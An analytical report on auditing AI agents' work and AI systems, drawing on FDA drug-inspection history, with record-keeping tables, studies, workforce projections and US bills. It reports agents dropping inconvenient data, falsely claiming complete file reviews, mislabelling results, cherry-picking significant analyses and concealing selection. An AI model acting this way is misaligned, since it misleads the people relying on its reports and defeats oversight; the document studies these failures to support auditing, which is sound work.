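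Europe's draft Annex 22 drew about 1,300 comments, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* says the consultation suggested support for allowing generative AI in medicines manufacturing. The agency held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026 to consider how companies might control the risks. It asked experts how reliably technical safeguards could prevent or detect fabricated data, and whether some critical decisions would be unsafe no matter how safeguards and human oversight were combined.

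In *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, Drapeau (2026) takes the workshop as a sign that EMA may relax the ban. That is a reasonable guess, but EMA has not said so, and the ban was still in the published draft in early November. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) of a June meeting lists early 2027 as the expected publication date.

The draft would let a company test a permitted model less thoroughly if a person makes the final decision. The company would then have to monitor that person's training and consistency, as it would for any manual task. Checking outputs one at a time may still not be enough, as the consultant Sachin Bhandari explains in Pharmaceutical Online. A client's AI tool proposed risk ratings for departures from procedure, and the quality team approved each one. When Bhandari and the client later sorted several months of ratings by site, they saw that one packaging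 site had never received a high rating.

The model was trained on data from a factory that made sterile products. It gave a low or medium rating when it didn't find words such as "sterile". Each rating had looked plausible to the person who approved it. Similarly, FDA's statistical reviewers could see a suspicious change in the ratio in bioequivalence studies only when they compared many volunteers.

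### Applying ALCOA to an AI analysis

Suppose a company asks an AI agent whether its data support a 24-month shelf life for a drug. The agent receives measurements from six batches, each of which started at 100 percent of the labelled strength and must not fall below 90. The software that runs the agent keeps this log, with invented figures:

| Time | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | Opened the data file | Six batches |
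| 10:05 | Calculated the average loss of strength for all six | 0.45 points a month |
| 10:06 | Calculated the shelf life | 22.2 months |
| 10:09 | Removed batch 4 and repeated both calculations | 0.40 points a month, 25 months |
| 10:14 | Wrote the report | "The data support a 24-month shelf life" |

The shelf life is the number of months the drug takes to lose ten points:

> All six batches: 10 ÷ 0.45 = 22.2 months
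>
> Without batch 4: 10 ÷ 0.40 = 25 months

In practice, the calculation would also allow for measurement uncertainty. An auditor can work out from the two averages that batch 4 lost 0.70 points a month (6 × 0.45 − 5 × 0.40) and would have fallen below 90 percent after about 14 months. If the report gives only the 25-month figure, that figure comes from a genuine calculation but leaves out the batch that mattered most.

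The ALCOA test, which inspectors apply to laboratory records, can show what an auditor would need in order to discover this:

| Record | Quality it supports | What it can establish here |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Attributable | Which system did the analysis |
| Instructions | Attributable | Whether someone asked for a particular answer |
| Inputs | Original | That the agent received all six batches |
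| Tool calls | Contemporaneous | What the agent did, and in what order |
| Intermediate files | Original, legible | How the agent calculated 25 months |
| Discarded runs | Complete (from ALCOA+) | That the first answer was 22.2 months |
| Final claim | Accurate | Whether the conclusion follows from the calculations |
| Human approver | Attributable | Who accepted the report |

The log has to record the model version as well as the product name, because the supplier may change the model behind the product. Drapeau points out that a supplier can also change the model's standing instructions and safety filters on its own schedule. If the agent gives part of the job to other agents, the log has to show which agent did what. An agent that works under an employee's login would recreate the problem at Concord Laboratories, where a user name in the log could refer to any of several people.

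Asking an agent to find out whether the data support 24 months is very different from asking it to find a defensible way to support 24 months. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers told two agents to choose, among defensible methods, the result that best fitted a hypothesis. The estimates hardly changed. The share that were significantly negative rose from 18.7 to 26.0 percent for one agent and from 23.4 to 24.7 percent for the other, and both differences could easily be chance. But the first agent's written verdicts shifted towards the hypothesis, which an auditor who checked only its numbers would have missed.

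The company should keep the exact input file the agent received, along with a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. If anyone later alters the file, its hash will no longer match the saved one.

The log of an agent's tool calls should include both the agent's command and what the tool returned, because a command to open a file may fail. It should also record the time of each step as it happens. An account the agent writes at the end is no more contemporaneous than a notebook page an analyst fills in the next day.

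**Intermediate files** include the code the agent wrote. Asking the same model the same question again may produce a different analysis, because generative models choose their words partly at random. But running the saved code on the saved data should give 25 months every time, much as an inspector can recalculate a result from a chromatogram.

**Discarded runs.** A record that omits the 22.2 could arguably pass the original ALCOA test, but not ALCOA+ or FDA's test of contextual integrity. Discarded runs matter more in AI-generated work than in chromatography, because an agent can try dozens of analyses in the time a laboratory takes to run one injection.

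An auditor has to trace each number in the report to the run that produced it and then judge whether the conclusion follows.

The human approver's name and a date show who is responsible. A record of the files the approver opened would also show whether they had seen the first calculation or had read only the report, just as Able's quality unit read only the printouts.

### Why an explanation is weaker evidence than a log

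There might be a good reason to leave out batch 4. Suppose the auditor asks the agent, and it answers that the storage chamber for that batch had overheated. That answer may be true, but it isn't a record of what happened at 10:09. As Drapeau puts it, a model asked to explain its reasoning "produces more model output". If someone asks in a new session, the model may have to rely entirely on whatever part of the old log it receives.

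*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) cites studies of earlier models in which the reasoning a model gave did not reflect the process that produced its answer, even when the model had no incentive to deceive.

The auditor can still use the explanation as a lead. They can check the chamber's temperature record to see whether it overheated, and the log to see whether the agent opened that record before removing the batch. If the agent never looked at the temperatures, overheating can't have been its reason, even if the chamber did overheat. FDA likewise looked for evidence of the pressure fluctuations that Sri Krishna's laboratory had blamed.

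Notes that an agent writes while it works are more useful than an explanation it gives afterwards, because they come before anyone has questioned the result. They are most convincing when they count against the agent. Alfaqeeh and colleagues summarise a 2026 case study called InnovationEval, in which agents ran many nearly identical experiments and submitted the best result for each data set. The agents mentioned this only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts showed they knew. Once the researcher corrected for the improper selection, little of the claimed improvement remained.

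If the agent can edit or delete its log, the log is no better than an audit trail controlled by the analyst it monitors, so the company should store it where the agent can't change it. Even a secure log, like any audit trail, can't show that the original measurements were true.

### False claims of finished work

AI companies have disclosed cases in which their agents misreported what they had done. Researchers have measured how often this happens in controlled tests.

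In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents to review collections of files, such as the code for a billing service or a set of mathematical proofs. They tested twelve models on five tasks, usually 20 times each. Each model could handle the text of all the files at once. Nobody pressured the agents or told them to hide anything, but the prompts did ask them to say how they had decided what to review.

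The researchers compared each agent's report with the log of what its tools had returned. They counted a file as opened if the agent had seen even one line found only in that file.

| Outcome | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 | 32% |
| Missed files and said so | 152 | 13% |
| Missed files and didn't mention it | 213 | 19% |
| Missed files but claimed a complete review | 409 | 36% |

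Of the 774 incomplete reviews, 80 percent were therefore misleading. The figure ranged from 59 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to 96 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, so these rates may be out of date. They also come from one kind of task, and an agent may be more likely to skip files when reading a whole folder than when doing a single calculation.

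Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files to see whether the false claims mattered. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file. They probably missed more because they hadn't read the relevant files, rather than because they made the false claim. But the claim left the user with no warning that someone should check the rest.

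Like FDA's 1991 policy, Smyth and colleagues' test doesn't depend on intent, only on whether the agent did the work it reported. Training may be one cause of false reports. Developers reward models for work that appears successful, so a model may learn that a confident report scores better than an admission of failure. An analyst at Able who expected to suffer for reporting a failing result had a similar incentive.

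Many false claims start from something true. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes a task in which an agent had to add the same indexes, which help software find data quickly, to new, rebuilt and recovered database tables. Two tests of the indexes passed, and the agent reported that all tasks were complete. But its code stopped before adding the indexes to tables with certain kinds of keys. A reviewer who reran the two tests would have seen them pass without discovering that the work was incomplete.

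About 69 percent of the inaccurate claims in that study overstated how far the agent had succeeded. The study sorted only claims already known to be wrong, so this figure is not the share of agents' reports that are inaccurate. The same caution applies to *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), which sorted failures described by users. In 679 of them (10.3 percent), the agent had misrepresented its own actions. Users who were satisfied with an agent, or who never noticed a false report, had no failure to describe.

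*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) reports the most extreme result, though from a very small test. One research agent claimed success on all eight of its tasks, and a check could verify none of them. The gap between claimed and verified success closed only when the researchers changed the software to require the agent to pass verification checks.

### Invented and misplaced results

AI agents can now run experiments and write whole research papers, and several studies have found results in those papers that the underlying work doesn't support. MLR-Bench, a 2025 test of agents on machine-learning research, found invented or invalid experimental results in about 80 percent of the cases its researchers inspected. In a 2026 test called Into the Unknown, nine agents each worked on 15 open research problems, and only 21 of their 135 papers passed an integrity check by another AI model.

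Alfaqeeh and colleagues went back to Into the Unknown to check whether such failures are fabrication, as commentators often describe them. They and their assistants compared 256 numerical claims in 18 of the papers with the files the agents had left behind. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, measure or run. A minority had no source at all.

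Able's staff had done something similar when they put one sample's chromatogram under another sample's heading. In both cases, a real number has a false label. Able's staff did it on purpose, while an agent may have taken a figure from the wrong file by mistake. A reviewer can't tell from the files alone whether the mislabeling was deliberate, and someone who relies on the number is misled either way.

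An auditor who only searched the agent's files for each number in the report would have accepted between 87 and 95 percent of the misplaced numbers in this sample. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that also checks whether the text around a number points to the right source. Human reviewers agreed with 78 of its 85 approvals, or 92 percent.

But the program could approve only about a quarter of the claims. Human reviewers traced more than half of the claims it didn't approve, so treating every unapproved number as false would have been a serious mistake. An AI model given the same evidence recognised more of the sound claims but accepted about three times as many misplaced ones. An auditor might use the program to clear some of the numbers and spend the time saved checking the rest.

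The pass rate of 21 in 135 depends heavily on the judge. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a different company's model grade 30 of the papers, it passed twice as many of them as the original judge had. *Autonomous Research Agents* also cites audits in which AI reviewers inflated the scores of AI-written papers. These rates are therefore better evidence that the problem is common than of how common it is.

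Studies with human reviewers have found similar problems. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a study in which only ten of 37 papers by autonomous systems passed an automated review, and human reviewers then found invented or unsupported claims among the accepted papers. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) tested three leading agents in 13 areas of computer science and found that they routinely failed to carry out experiments properly and report them faithfully.

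### Choosing the best result

An agent can also mislead by running many sound analyses and reporting the one it likes best. Researchers often judge a result by its p-value, the probability of getting a result at least that strong by chance if there is no real effect. They usually call a result significant if the p-value is below 0.05. If there is no real effect, an agent that tries *k* independent analyses has this chance of finding at least one significant result:

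> 1 − 0.95^*k*

If there is no real effect and each analysis has a 5 percent chance of a false positive, ten independent analyses have a 40 percent chance of producing at least one, and 20 have a 64 percent chance. Analyses of the same data are not independent, so the true figures are usually lower, but they are still well above the 5 percent that a reader would assume from a report of one analysis.

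*Inference after coding agents* (2026) found that when agents analysed data from a well-known study of the minimum wage by the economists David Card and Alan Krueger, the p-values they reported were bunched just below 0.05. Most of the bunching came from agents trying different versions of the analysis, including different measures of employment. The behaviour varied with the model and the task. The researchers could study it because they had the agents' logs and code, and could rerun the analyses with other choices. A reader of a single final report would have seen one significant result, but not the other versions the agent had tried.

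Some agents have behaved better than people expected. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two projects in which agents wrote full papers on questions that human researchers had already studied but not yet published. The agents started with more marketable claims and dropped them in favour of negative results, although seven of the 11 people asked had expected the agent to select favourable results.

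In five places, an agent working on part of a project invented or misrepresented results. The agent in charge caught all five before the final draft because the researchers had specifically told it to check the others' work. Two papers are too few to give a reliable rate, but they suggest that a second reviewer with clear instructions can help, even if it is also an AI agent.

### Accurate records of poor work

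An analysis can have complete records and still be poor. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees. This result is about the quality of the work, not how often the models made false claims.

An earlier round of the same tests illustrates the difference. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had to evaluate other models. Astra set the limit on how much text they could produce too low, so 22 percent of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

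Someone has to know the subject well enough to recognise such a mistake, unless a computer can check the entire result, as it can with a formal mathematical proof. The 22 percent was a real measurement from the right experiment, so an auditor who only traced it to its source would have approved it.

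## How long an AI audit workforce could take to build

People who know a subject well and can also read an agent's log can audit either AI systems or the work those systems produce. Those who audit systems might test whether a model could help someone build a weapon, or check that a company monitors its agents as it promised. Others check work such as the shelf-life report that left out batch 4. Governments have created bodies to audit AI systems, but auditing the work is still left mostly to whoever receives it.

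### Who audits AI systems now

| Body | What it is | How it gets access to models |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Part of the European Commission | Can demand it under the EU's AI Act |
| UK AI Security Institute | Government body that tests advanced models | Companies' agreement |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Part of the US Commerce Department | Mainly companies' agreement |
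| METR | Nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do | Companies' agreement |
| AVERI | Nonprofit that develops and promotes outside audits | Companies' agreement |

The Commission has had the strongest powers since 2 August 2026, when it gained the authority to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and request access to the model, including its source code. It can also restrict a model's sale and fine the provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. FDA was in a similar position in 1997, when it gained the right to see audit trails that most of its investigators could not use until years later.

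The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), a summary of a draft AI law, puts CAISI's appropriation at $15 million. That would pay for about 50 people, assuming each costs $300,000 a year with overheads, and they have to write standards as well as test models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a federal rule requiring tests before release would bind only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every new frontier model, meaning the most capable ones.

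Access has long been a weak point in AI auditing. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) surveyed audit systems in fields from finance to nursing homes and found that all of them gave auditors some way to see confidential information. Outside auditors of AI often had no such access. An evaluator who depends on a company's goodwill may also hesitate to publish an embarrassing result, because the company can refuse access next time.

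Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that six American companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) agreed in early December to hire an external auditor by 31 December. By the same date, each will form an internal team to monitor model safety and publish a timetable for technical controls. They will have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to convene an independent board committee by then to review compliance.

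The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The auditors are also due to arrive a month before the standards they might audit against. The companies have less than four weeks to hire, which is too short to train new auditors, so they will have to use people who already do this work or something close to it. Their new internal teams will need many of the same people.

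### Who audits the work

At Purolea, FDA drug investigators audited AI-generated work during a factory inspection. Elsewhere the job may fall to a quality unit, a programmer reviewing code or a referee for a scientific journal. Raji and colleagues use three conventional categories that help sort these auditors. A first-party audit is a company's check of its own product, a second-party audit is done by a customer or someone the customer hires, and a third-party audit is done by an ostensibly independent outsider.

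Most checks of AI-generated work are probably first-party, done by the company that ran the agent, or second-party, done by the client who paid for the report, since they have the most immediate reason to look. Either may lack the log of the agent's work. A client who receives a PDF stating a 25-month shelf life can't open the discarded calculation, however skilled they are.

An outside auditor can lose control of its findings to the company that hired it. Raji and colleagues cite the consultancy ORCAA's audit of HireVue, which sells AI tools for hiring. HireVue controlled publication, and conflicting accounts of the audit followed. A consultant in that position may not be independent in practice, even if it is a third party by contract.

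Formal credentials mostly concern AI systems and how companies manage them. ISACA, a professional body for people who audit computer systems, offers an AI audit credential to those who already hold an auditing qualification. Companies can have their AI management certified against the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. Such credentials can show that someone knows the vocabulary and the usual controls, but they are weaker evidence that the person could find the 22.2-month result in an agent's log.

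Nobody needs a licence to audit AI-generated work as such. An auditor of the shelf-life report would need to understand drug stability and statistics, read the agent's code and know how agents tend to misreport their work. A chemist who already reviews stability studies understands drug stability and statistics, and could learn the rest on the job. Someone who can read agent logs but has never seen a stability study would probably take longer to train. This suggests recruiting auditors from the professions that already check this kind of work by hand.

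### An early estimate of the staff needed

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, made an early attempt to estimate how many people a government would need to audit advanced AI. They examined nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries and counted the public employees who worked on audits in seven of them. They then scaled those numbers to the American AI industry, which they took to be worth $25 billion. These are five of the seven:

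| Industry | Public audit staff | Scaled to a $25 billion AI industry |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Cybersecurity of power grids | Under 30 | 250–400 |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Accounting | Under 30 | Under 30 |

Stein and colleagues concluded that a jurisdiction such as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of audit staff if AI remained risky and a few companies dominated it. They called the estimates rough and acknowledged that demand for audits may not follow the size of the industry.

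The caution is justified, because the largest figure in the table is scaled up from only 40 people. If the scaling was proportional, those 40 oversaw an activity worth roughly $0.5 to $0.8 billion, so a few more or fewer employees would have changed the estimate by hundreds of people. The estimates also grow with revenue. Under the aviation comparison, an AI industry worth $75 billion would need 1,800 to 2,700 auditors, even if the number of companies and models stayed the same.

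Another way to estimate the number is to count the work. Stein and colleagues assumed that collecting evidence about a single threat could take up to a dozen auditors. The Institute for Security and Technology counted roughly five frontier companies, and Trahan's office listed four areas of risk: cybersecurity, biosecurity, help with weapons of mass destruction, and loss of control over AI. A full team for every company and every area would need:

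> 5 companies × 4 areas × 12 auditors = 240 auditors

If one team per area went from company to company, 48 people would be enough, but companies would release new models while waiting to be audited. The count supports "hundreds" better than the revenue comparison does, because it doesn't depend on sales figures. An earlier American proposal, which concerned algorithms in general, was much smaller. The Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022 called for 75 new staff at the Federal Trade Commission, according to Raji and colleagues.

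None of these estimates includes people to audit AI-generated work. Five companies may make the leading models, but any drug company, bank or university can use them. If only 1,000 organisations each needed one experienced auditor, the total would be about four times the 240 calculated above.

Stein and colleagues argued that public bodies should carry out the most safety-critical tests, especially those that require access to a model's internal workings. Private firms could check how a company is governed, or run standard tests that need only the model's answers. In several industries they studied, public bodies learned through continued access and wrote more standardised guidelines, and private auditors gradually took over some of the work. If AI auditing follows that pattern, a government that hands everything to private auditors at the start may never learn enough to supervise them.

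### The American bills

Three serious bills on frontier AI were before Congress in early December 2026, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and a system of evaluations, but they differ over who would do the testing:

| Bill | Who would test | What the test would decide |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Whether a model meets government safety standards; the Commerce Secretary could block it |
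| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Whether a model gets the approval it needs for release |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standard |

SAFE would need the most government staff. Its evaluators would test models before companies used them internally and again before public release. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require a set level of human oversight of AI research. To check that oversight, an evaluator would have to follow the research as it happened, which takes more time than testing a finished model.

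The bill's sponsors released an outline of it in November. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), the Republican co-sponsor, Celeste Maloy, said it "brings in an outside set of eyes". Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem, because AI is advancing so quickly. But 18 months is a short time for recruiting auditors, since FDA needs that long to prepare a beginner to inspect an American drug plant alone.

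Senator Adam Schiff, who sponsored MONITOR, also wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that "truly independent monitors" inside the companies are one of the most promising suggestions. Monitors who stay at one company could learn its systems far better than a visitor could, but they might also come to depend on its staff for explanations or hope to be hired by it.

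FRONTIER grew out of the Great American AI Act, a June 2026 discussion draft by Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte. The first version of the bill would have required independent audits of large developers, as the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reported. Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

The June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, plus fees from developers and auditors, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. CAISI could have hired technical experts at salaries above the normal federal scale. At the assumed $300,000 each, $100 million would pay for about 330 people, although Congress often authorises more money than it later provides. The draft had a long section on the workforce, with scholarships, teacher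 training and community college centres for AI, but the summary lists no programme specifically for training auditors.

Under the draft, CAISI would have licensed private auditors and could have revoked a licence for a serious lack of independence or for obsolete methods. Revoking licences for obsolete methods is a good idea, because a drug auditor who still read only printouts in 2015 would have deserved to lose a licence. But CAISI could have enforced that rule only if its own staff knew which methods were obsolete, so the government would still have needed experienced people of its own.

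Supporters of private auditing think competition would keep the quality of auditors high. In a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of the organisation Fathom called for a competitive market of verifiers "who are accountable for real-world outcomes". The June draft would have weakened that accountability by protecting auditors from claims over losses caused by a model they had audited. An auditor that missed a serious problem could have lost its licence but would not have had to pay the victims.

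The Institute for Security and Technology notes that private assessors would have to start from scratch, and that with only about five companies to assess, the government might be faster and more independent. Experience with drug regulation supports using the government for the first few years. Drug companies' own auditors found nothing wrong at Synchron and Panexcell, while FDA's reviewers could compare many companies' data and had no contract to lose. If the number of frontier companies rose to 50, the case for private help would be much stronger.

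### What the drug history predicts

If AI auditing develops as drug inspection did, the first auditors will mostly read what companies prepare for them. This has already happened at FDA, which largely deferred to companies' own benchmarks on limited, retrospective data when it assessed medical devices that use AI, according to Raji and colleagues.

A government laboratory can also run its own tests and miss something important. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology regularly tested face recognition systems, but for years it did not think to measure whether they worked equally well for different groups, even though it had the systems and the test results. It began measuring this only after outside researchers published an audit called Gender Shades. According to Raji and colleagues, the later tests showed that the systems could misidentify Asian and African American people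 up to 100 times as often as white men.

AI auditors start with one advantage over drug inspectors in 2005, because researchers already check agents' reports against the agents' logs and files. But the prediction is about hired auditors, who have a client, a budget and a deadline. It will be wrong if most audit reports in 2027 state how many test runs the company made, how many the auditor opened, and who chose the ones that were opened. If companies keep the reports secret, outsiders won't be able to tell whether the prediction was right.

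For AI-generated work, the equivalent would be inspectors routinely asking for agents' logs before a scandal forced them to. FDA did not ask Purolea for any such logs, though it needed them less in that case.

The history of drug regulation also suggests that an insider will expose the first large case, meaning one where false records force people to withdraw or redo AI-generated work that many others relied on.

 

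Tips probably led the FDA to Able and certainly exposed Ranbaxy, and a whistleblower appears to have helped French inspectors at GVK. Software and reviewers did not find large cases without such help until later.

There are already signs of insiders coming forward about AI systems. In September 2026 a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to the Senate's leaders to ask for mandatory, independent audits (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). They cited "multiple whistleblower accounts" and that summer's incidents with groups of AI agents. Raji and colleagues recount that Google had earlier dismissed researchers on its internal AI team and blocked critiques of large language models. But these accounts are mostly about how companies handle risk, and an agent that breaks out of a test environment has not necessarily falsified a record. The accounts show that employees are willing to speak,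 but they don't establish that the prediction has come true.

The prediction would be wrong if a routine audit, a screening program or an outside researcher uncovered the first large case without a tip. Gender Shades tested commercial face recognition from outside the companies that made it, so an outside researcher could plausibly find the first case. Someone who suspects an AI-written analysis can sometimes check it by rerunning it on public data. If the data are private, as a drug company's stability results usually are, an insider is more likely to be the first to know.

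The June draft would have protected some of these insiders. An AI company that retaliated against an employee or contractor for lawfully reporting a violation of federal AI law would have had to reinstate them and pay twice their lost wages with interest, plus damages and legal costs. That might have helped someone in Thakur's position at an AI company, but it may not have covered a drug company employee who reported that managers had told an agent to find a way to support 24 months.

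A third prediction is that detailed guidance will come years after auditors need it. Most of the guidance on drug records came a decade or more after Able. Lawmakers have moved much faster on AI, passing general laws before any scandal comparable to Able. California, New York and Illinois have all enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier AI, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

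Part 11 also came early, eight years before Able. Practical advice on which log entries to read, how often to read them and what to do about a suspicious one took much longer. For an AI audit, such advice would cover how to sample an agent's runs, how long to keep the discarded ones and when to rerun an analysis. The prediction will be wrong if a regulator publishes instructions this specific by the end of 2028 and its own auditors use them. Another general statement that humans should oversee AI would not count against it.

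### How fast experience could grow

The last prediction is that the supply of experienced people, rather than money or legal powers, will limit the number of good audits. A simple projection shows how much that supply depends on training.

Suppose that a country starts with 10 senior auditors, that each trains *r* beginners at a time and that training takes *T* years. Beginners then become seniors and start training others. Auditors leave at an annual rate *a*, whatever their experience. In each training cycle, the number of seniors is multiplied by:

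> (1 + *r*) × e^(−*aT*)

If each senior auditor trains two people over a two-year cycle and turnover matches FDA's 22 percent a year, the number of seniors grows by a factor of 3 × e^(−0.44), or 1.93, each cycle. The 3 is the senior plus two trainees, and e^(−0.44) is the share of them who stay until the end of the cycle. Ten seniors become 19 after two years, 37 after four and 72 after six, and reach 100 after about seven.

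The two trainees per senior are an assumption, not a figure from FDA or an AI company. The other inputs come from drug inspection and may not fit AI either. Changing them makes a large difference:

| Trainees per senior | Training time | Annual loss | Growth per cycle | Years from 10 seniors to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 years | 22% | 1.93 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 2 years | 11% | 2.41 | 5.2 |
| 2 | 2 years | 30% | 1.65 | 9.2 |
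| 1 | 2 years | 22% | 1.29 | 18.2 |
| 3 | 2 years | 22% | 2.58 | 4.9 |
| 2 | 1 year | 22% | 2.41 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 3 years | 22% | 1.55 | 15.7 |
| 1 | 3 years | 22% | 1.03 | More than 200 |

In the last row, the workforce barely replaces the people it loses. Halving the loss rate saves less than two years in the main case, while cutting training from two years to one saves more than four. Shorter training helps because seniors can take on new trainees sooner and fewer trainees leave before finishing.

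A chemist or programmer who already reviews similar work and only has to learn how agents behave may be able to train in one year. Someone who has to learn both the subject and the forensic work could need three years. This is another reason to recruit from existing professions, although doing so leaves those professions with fewer reviewers.

Assigning more trainees to each senior would also build the workforce faster, but it would leave seniors less time for audits. If each beginner takes up a fifth of a senior's time, as in the earlier example of FDA's workforce, two trainees leave the senior 60 percent of the week for audits and five leave none. Seniors who supervise too many people may also produce auditors who have watched little real work. The projection would still count those auditors as experienced, which would make it too optimistic.

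AI auditors could leave at a higher rate than FDA's investigators. They may travel less, and travel drives many drug investigators away, but AI companies want the auditors' skills. The six companies that signed the White House pledges have promised to build internal monitoring teams at once. Anyone who leaves a government institute for one of these teams can no longer train the institute's new auditors.

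The time also depends on how many seniors a country starts with and how many it needs. On the main assumptions, a country that starts with 30 would reach 100 in under four years. A country that starts with 10 would reach 300 in about ten years and 1,000 in 14. Nobody has counted how many people can already audit an agent's work to the standard that Baker applied to a laboratory computer, partly because there is no accepted test.

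These times are long compared with the political deadlines. If training began the day SAFE became law, the law's main measures would take effect six months before the first trainees were ready. About seven of the original 10 seniors would still be there. The June draft's three years of funding would end before a second group finished. An agency could shorten this delay by starting training before a law passes.

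The projection assumes that agencies can always find and pay recruits, and that every trained auditor is willing and able to teach. It also leaves out AI tools that might do some of the auditing or training. The seven-year figure therefore illustrates how the workforce could grow under these assumptions and is not a forecast of when it will be ready.

An agency could test whether experience is the limit by planting false results in a set of agents' logs and giving the same logs to senior auditors and to beginners with three months of training. If the beginners found nearly as many false results in the same time, without raising many more false alarms, long apprenticeships would be unnecessary and the prediction would be wrong.

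This forecast would also be wrong if trained auditors had no work because companies refused to show them their logs. That could happen in Britain or the United States, where evaluators mostly depend on companies agreeing to give them access. In the EU, the Commission can demand access, so a shortage of experienced staff should become visible sooner, as a growing number of models that the Commission has the power to evaluate but hasn't evaluated.

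## Where the comparison with drug inspection fails

The predictions about AI auditing assume that it will develop much as drug inspection did. Several differences could make them wrong. One of the most obvious is that FDA has more power than many AI auditors. It can keep a drug off the market, while they can examine only what a company agrees to show them.

### The power to stop a sale

*Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), a report by the policy research group AI Now Institute, traces the FDA's power to its control over market entry. A company can't market a drug without the FDA's approval, so it has a strong reason to produce the evidence the agency wants. AI Now found no comparable approval requirement for AI, and wrote that fines often amount to "a budget line" for large technology firms. It also found that the FDA's power drops once a drug is on sale. This fits the Ranbaxy case, in which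 suspect drugs stayed on the American market for years after Thakur's tip.

The EU can now restrict the sale of an AI model, but evaluators in Britain and the United States still depend mostly on developers' consent. This is a serious weakness in auditing AI systems. It matters less in auditing AI-generated work, because the people who receive the work can often refuse it. The FDA can refuse a drug application that contains an unreliable stability report, whether a chemist or an AI agent wrote the report. Similarly, a journal can reject a paper, and a client can refuse to pay for work.

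The AI Now Institute similarly concluded that the FDA's approach carries over best to particular uses of AI. Nobody can list in advance all the harms a general-purpose model might cause, and AI Now notes that the makers of such models seldom make specific, testable claims. A report that a drug will last 24 months contains such a claim.

Some AI-generated work never needs outside approval. If a company uses an agent's analysis to decide which factory to close, no regulator will ask to see it. Requiring approval can also give people a reason to cheat, as it did at Able.

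### Penalties when nobody meant to deceive

Penalties for falsification work partly because people fear them. An AI agent can't be imprisoned, and barring one from drug work would achieve little if the company could quickly switch to another model. When an agent reports reading files it never opened, perhaps no person intended the false report or even knew about it.

The prediction that an insider will expose the first large case is weaker if an AI agent can falsify work without anyone knowing. At Able and Ranbaxy, managers gave orders and employees carried them out, so many people knew enough to inform FDA. If an agent drops an inconvenient batch and nobody opens its log, no employee will know to report it. Someone might still report that managers had stopped reviewing the agents' work or had ignored warnings about it. Insiders may therefore be more likely to reveal neglect than a particular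 false result.

Deterrence is easier to rescue, because many of FDA's sanctions fall on companies and don't require proof of intent. Suppose that 2 percent of the reports a company's agents write are seriously false, and that each false report costs the company $1 million if anyone discovers it. Checking a report costs $300 and catches three-quarters of the false ones before they do any harm. The average saving per report is:

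> 0.02 × 0.75 × $1,000,000 × chance of discovery = $15,000 × chance of discovery

Checking pays if the chance of discovery is above 2 percent (300 ÷ 15,000). If a false report cost only $100,000, the chance would have to be above 20 percent.

Liability can give a company a reason to check its agents' work, even though it doesn't threaten the agents themselves. It may also lead companies to choose models that misreport less, which would reward developers for training them to be accurate. But a company might respond by keeping no logs, so that nobody could find out what its agents had done. FDA dealt with this at Hisun by treating the missing data as a violation in itself.

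AI Now warns that it is hard to prove what caused harm from AI and to establish who is liable for it. A wrong shelf life in a report might come from the model, the software that ran it or the employee's instructions, and a different company may have supplied each part. A regulator could avoid much of the dispute over who is at fault by holding the company that issued the report responsible for everything in it, and leaving that company to recover its losses from suppliers.

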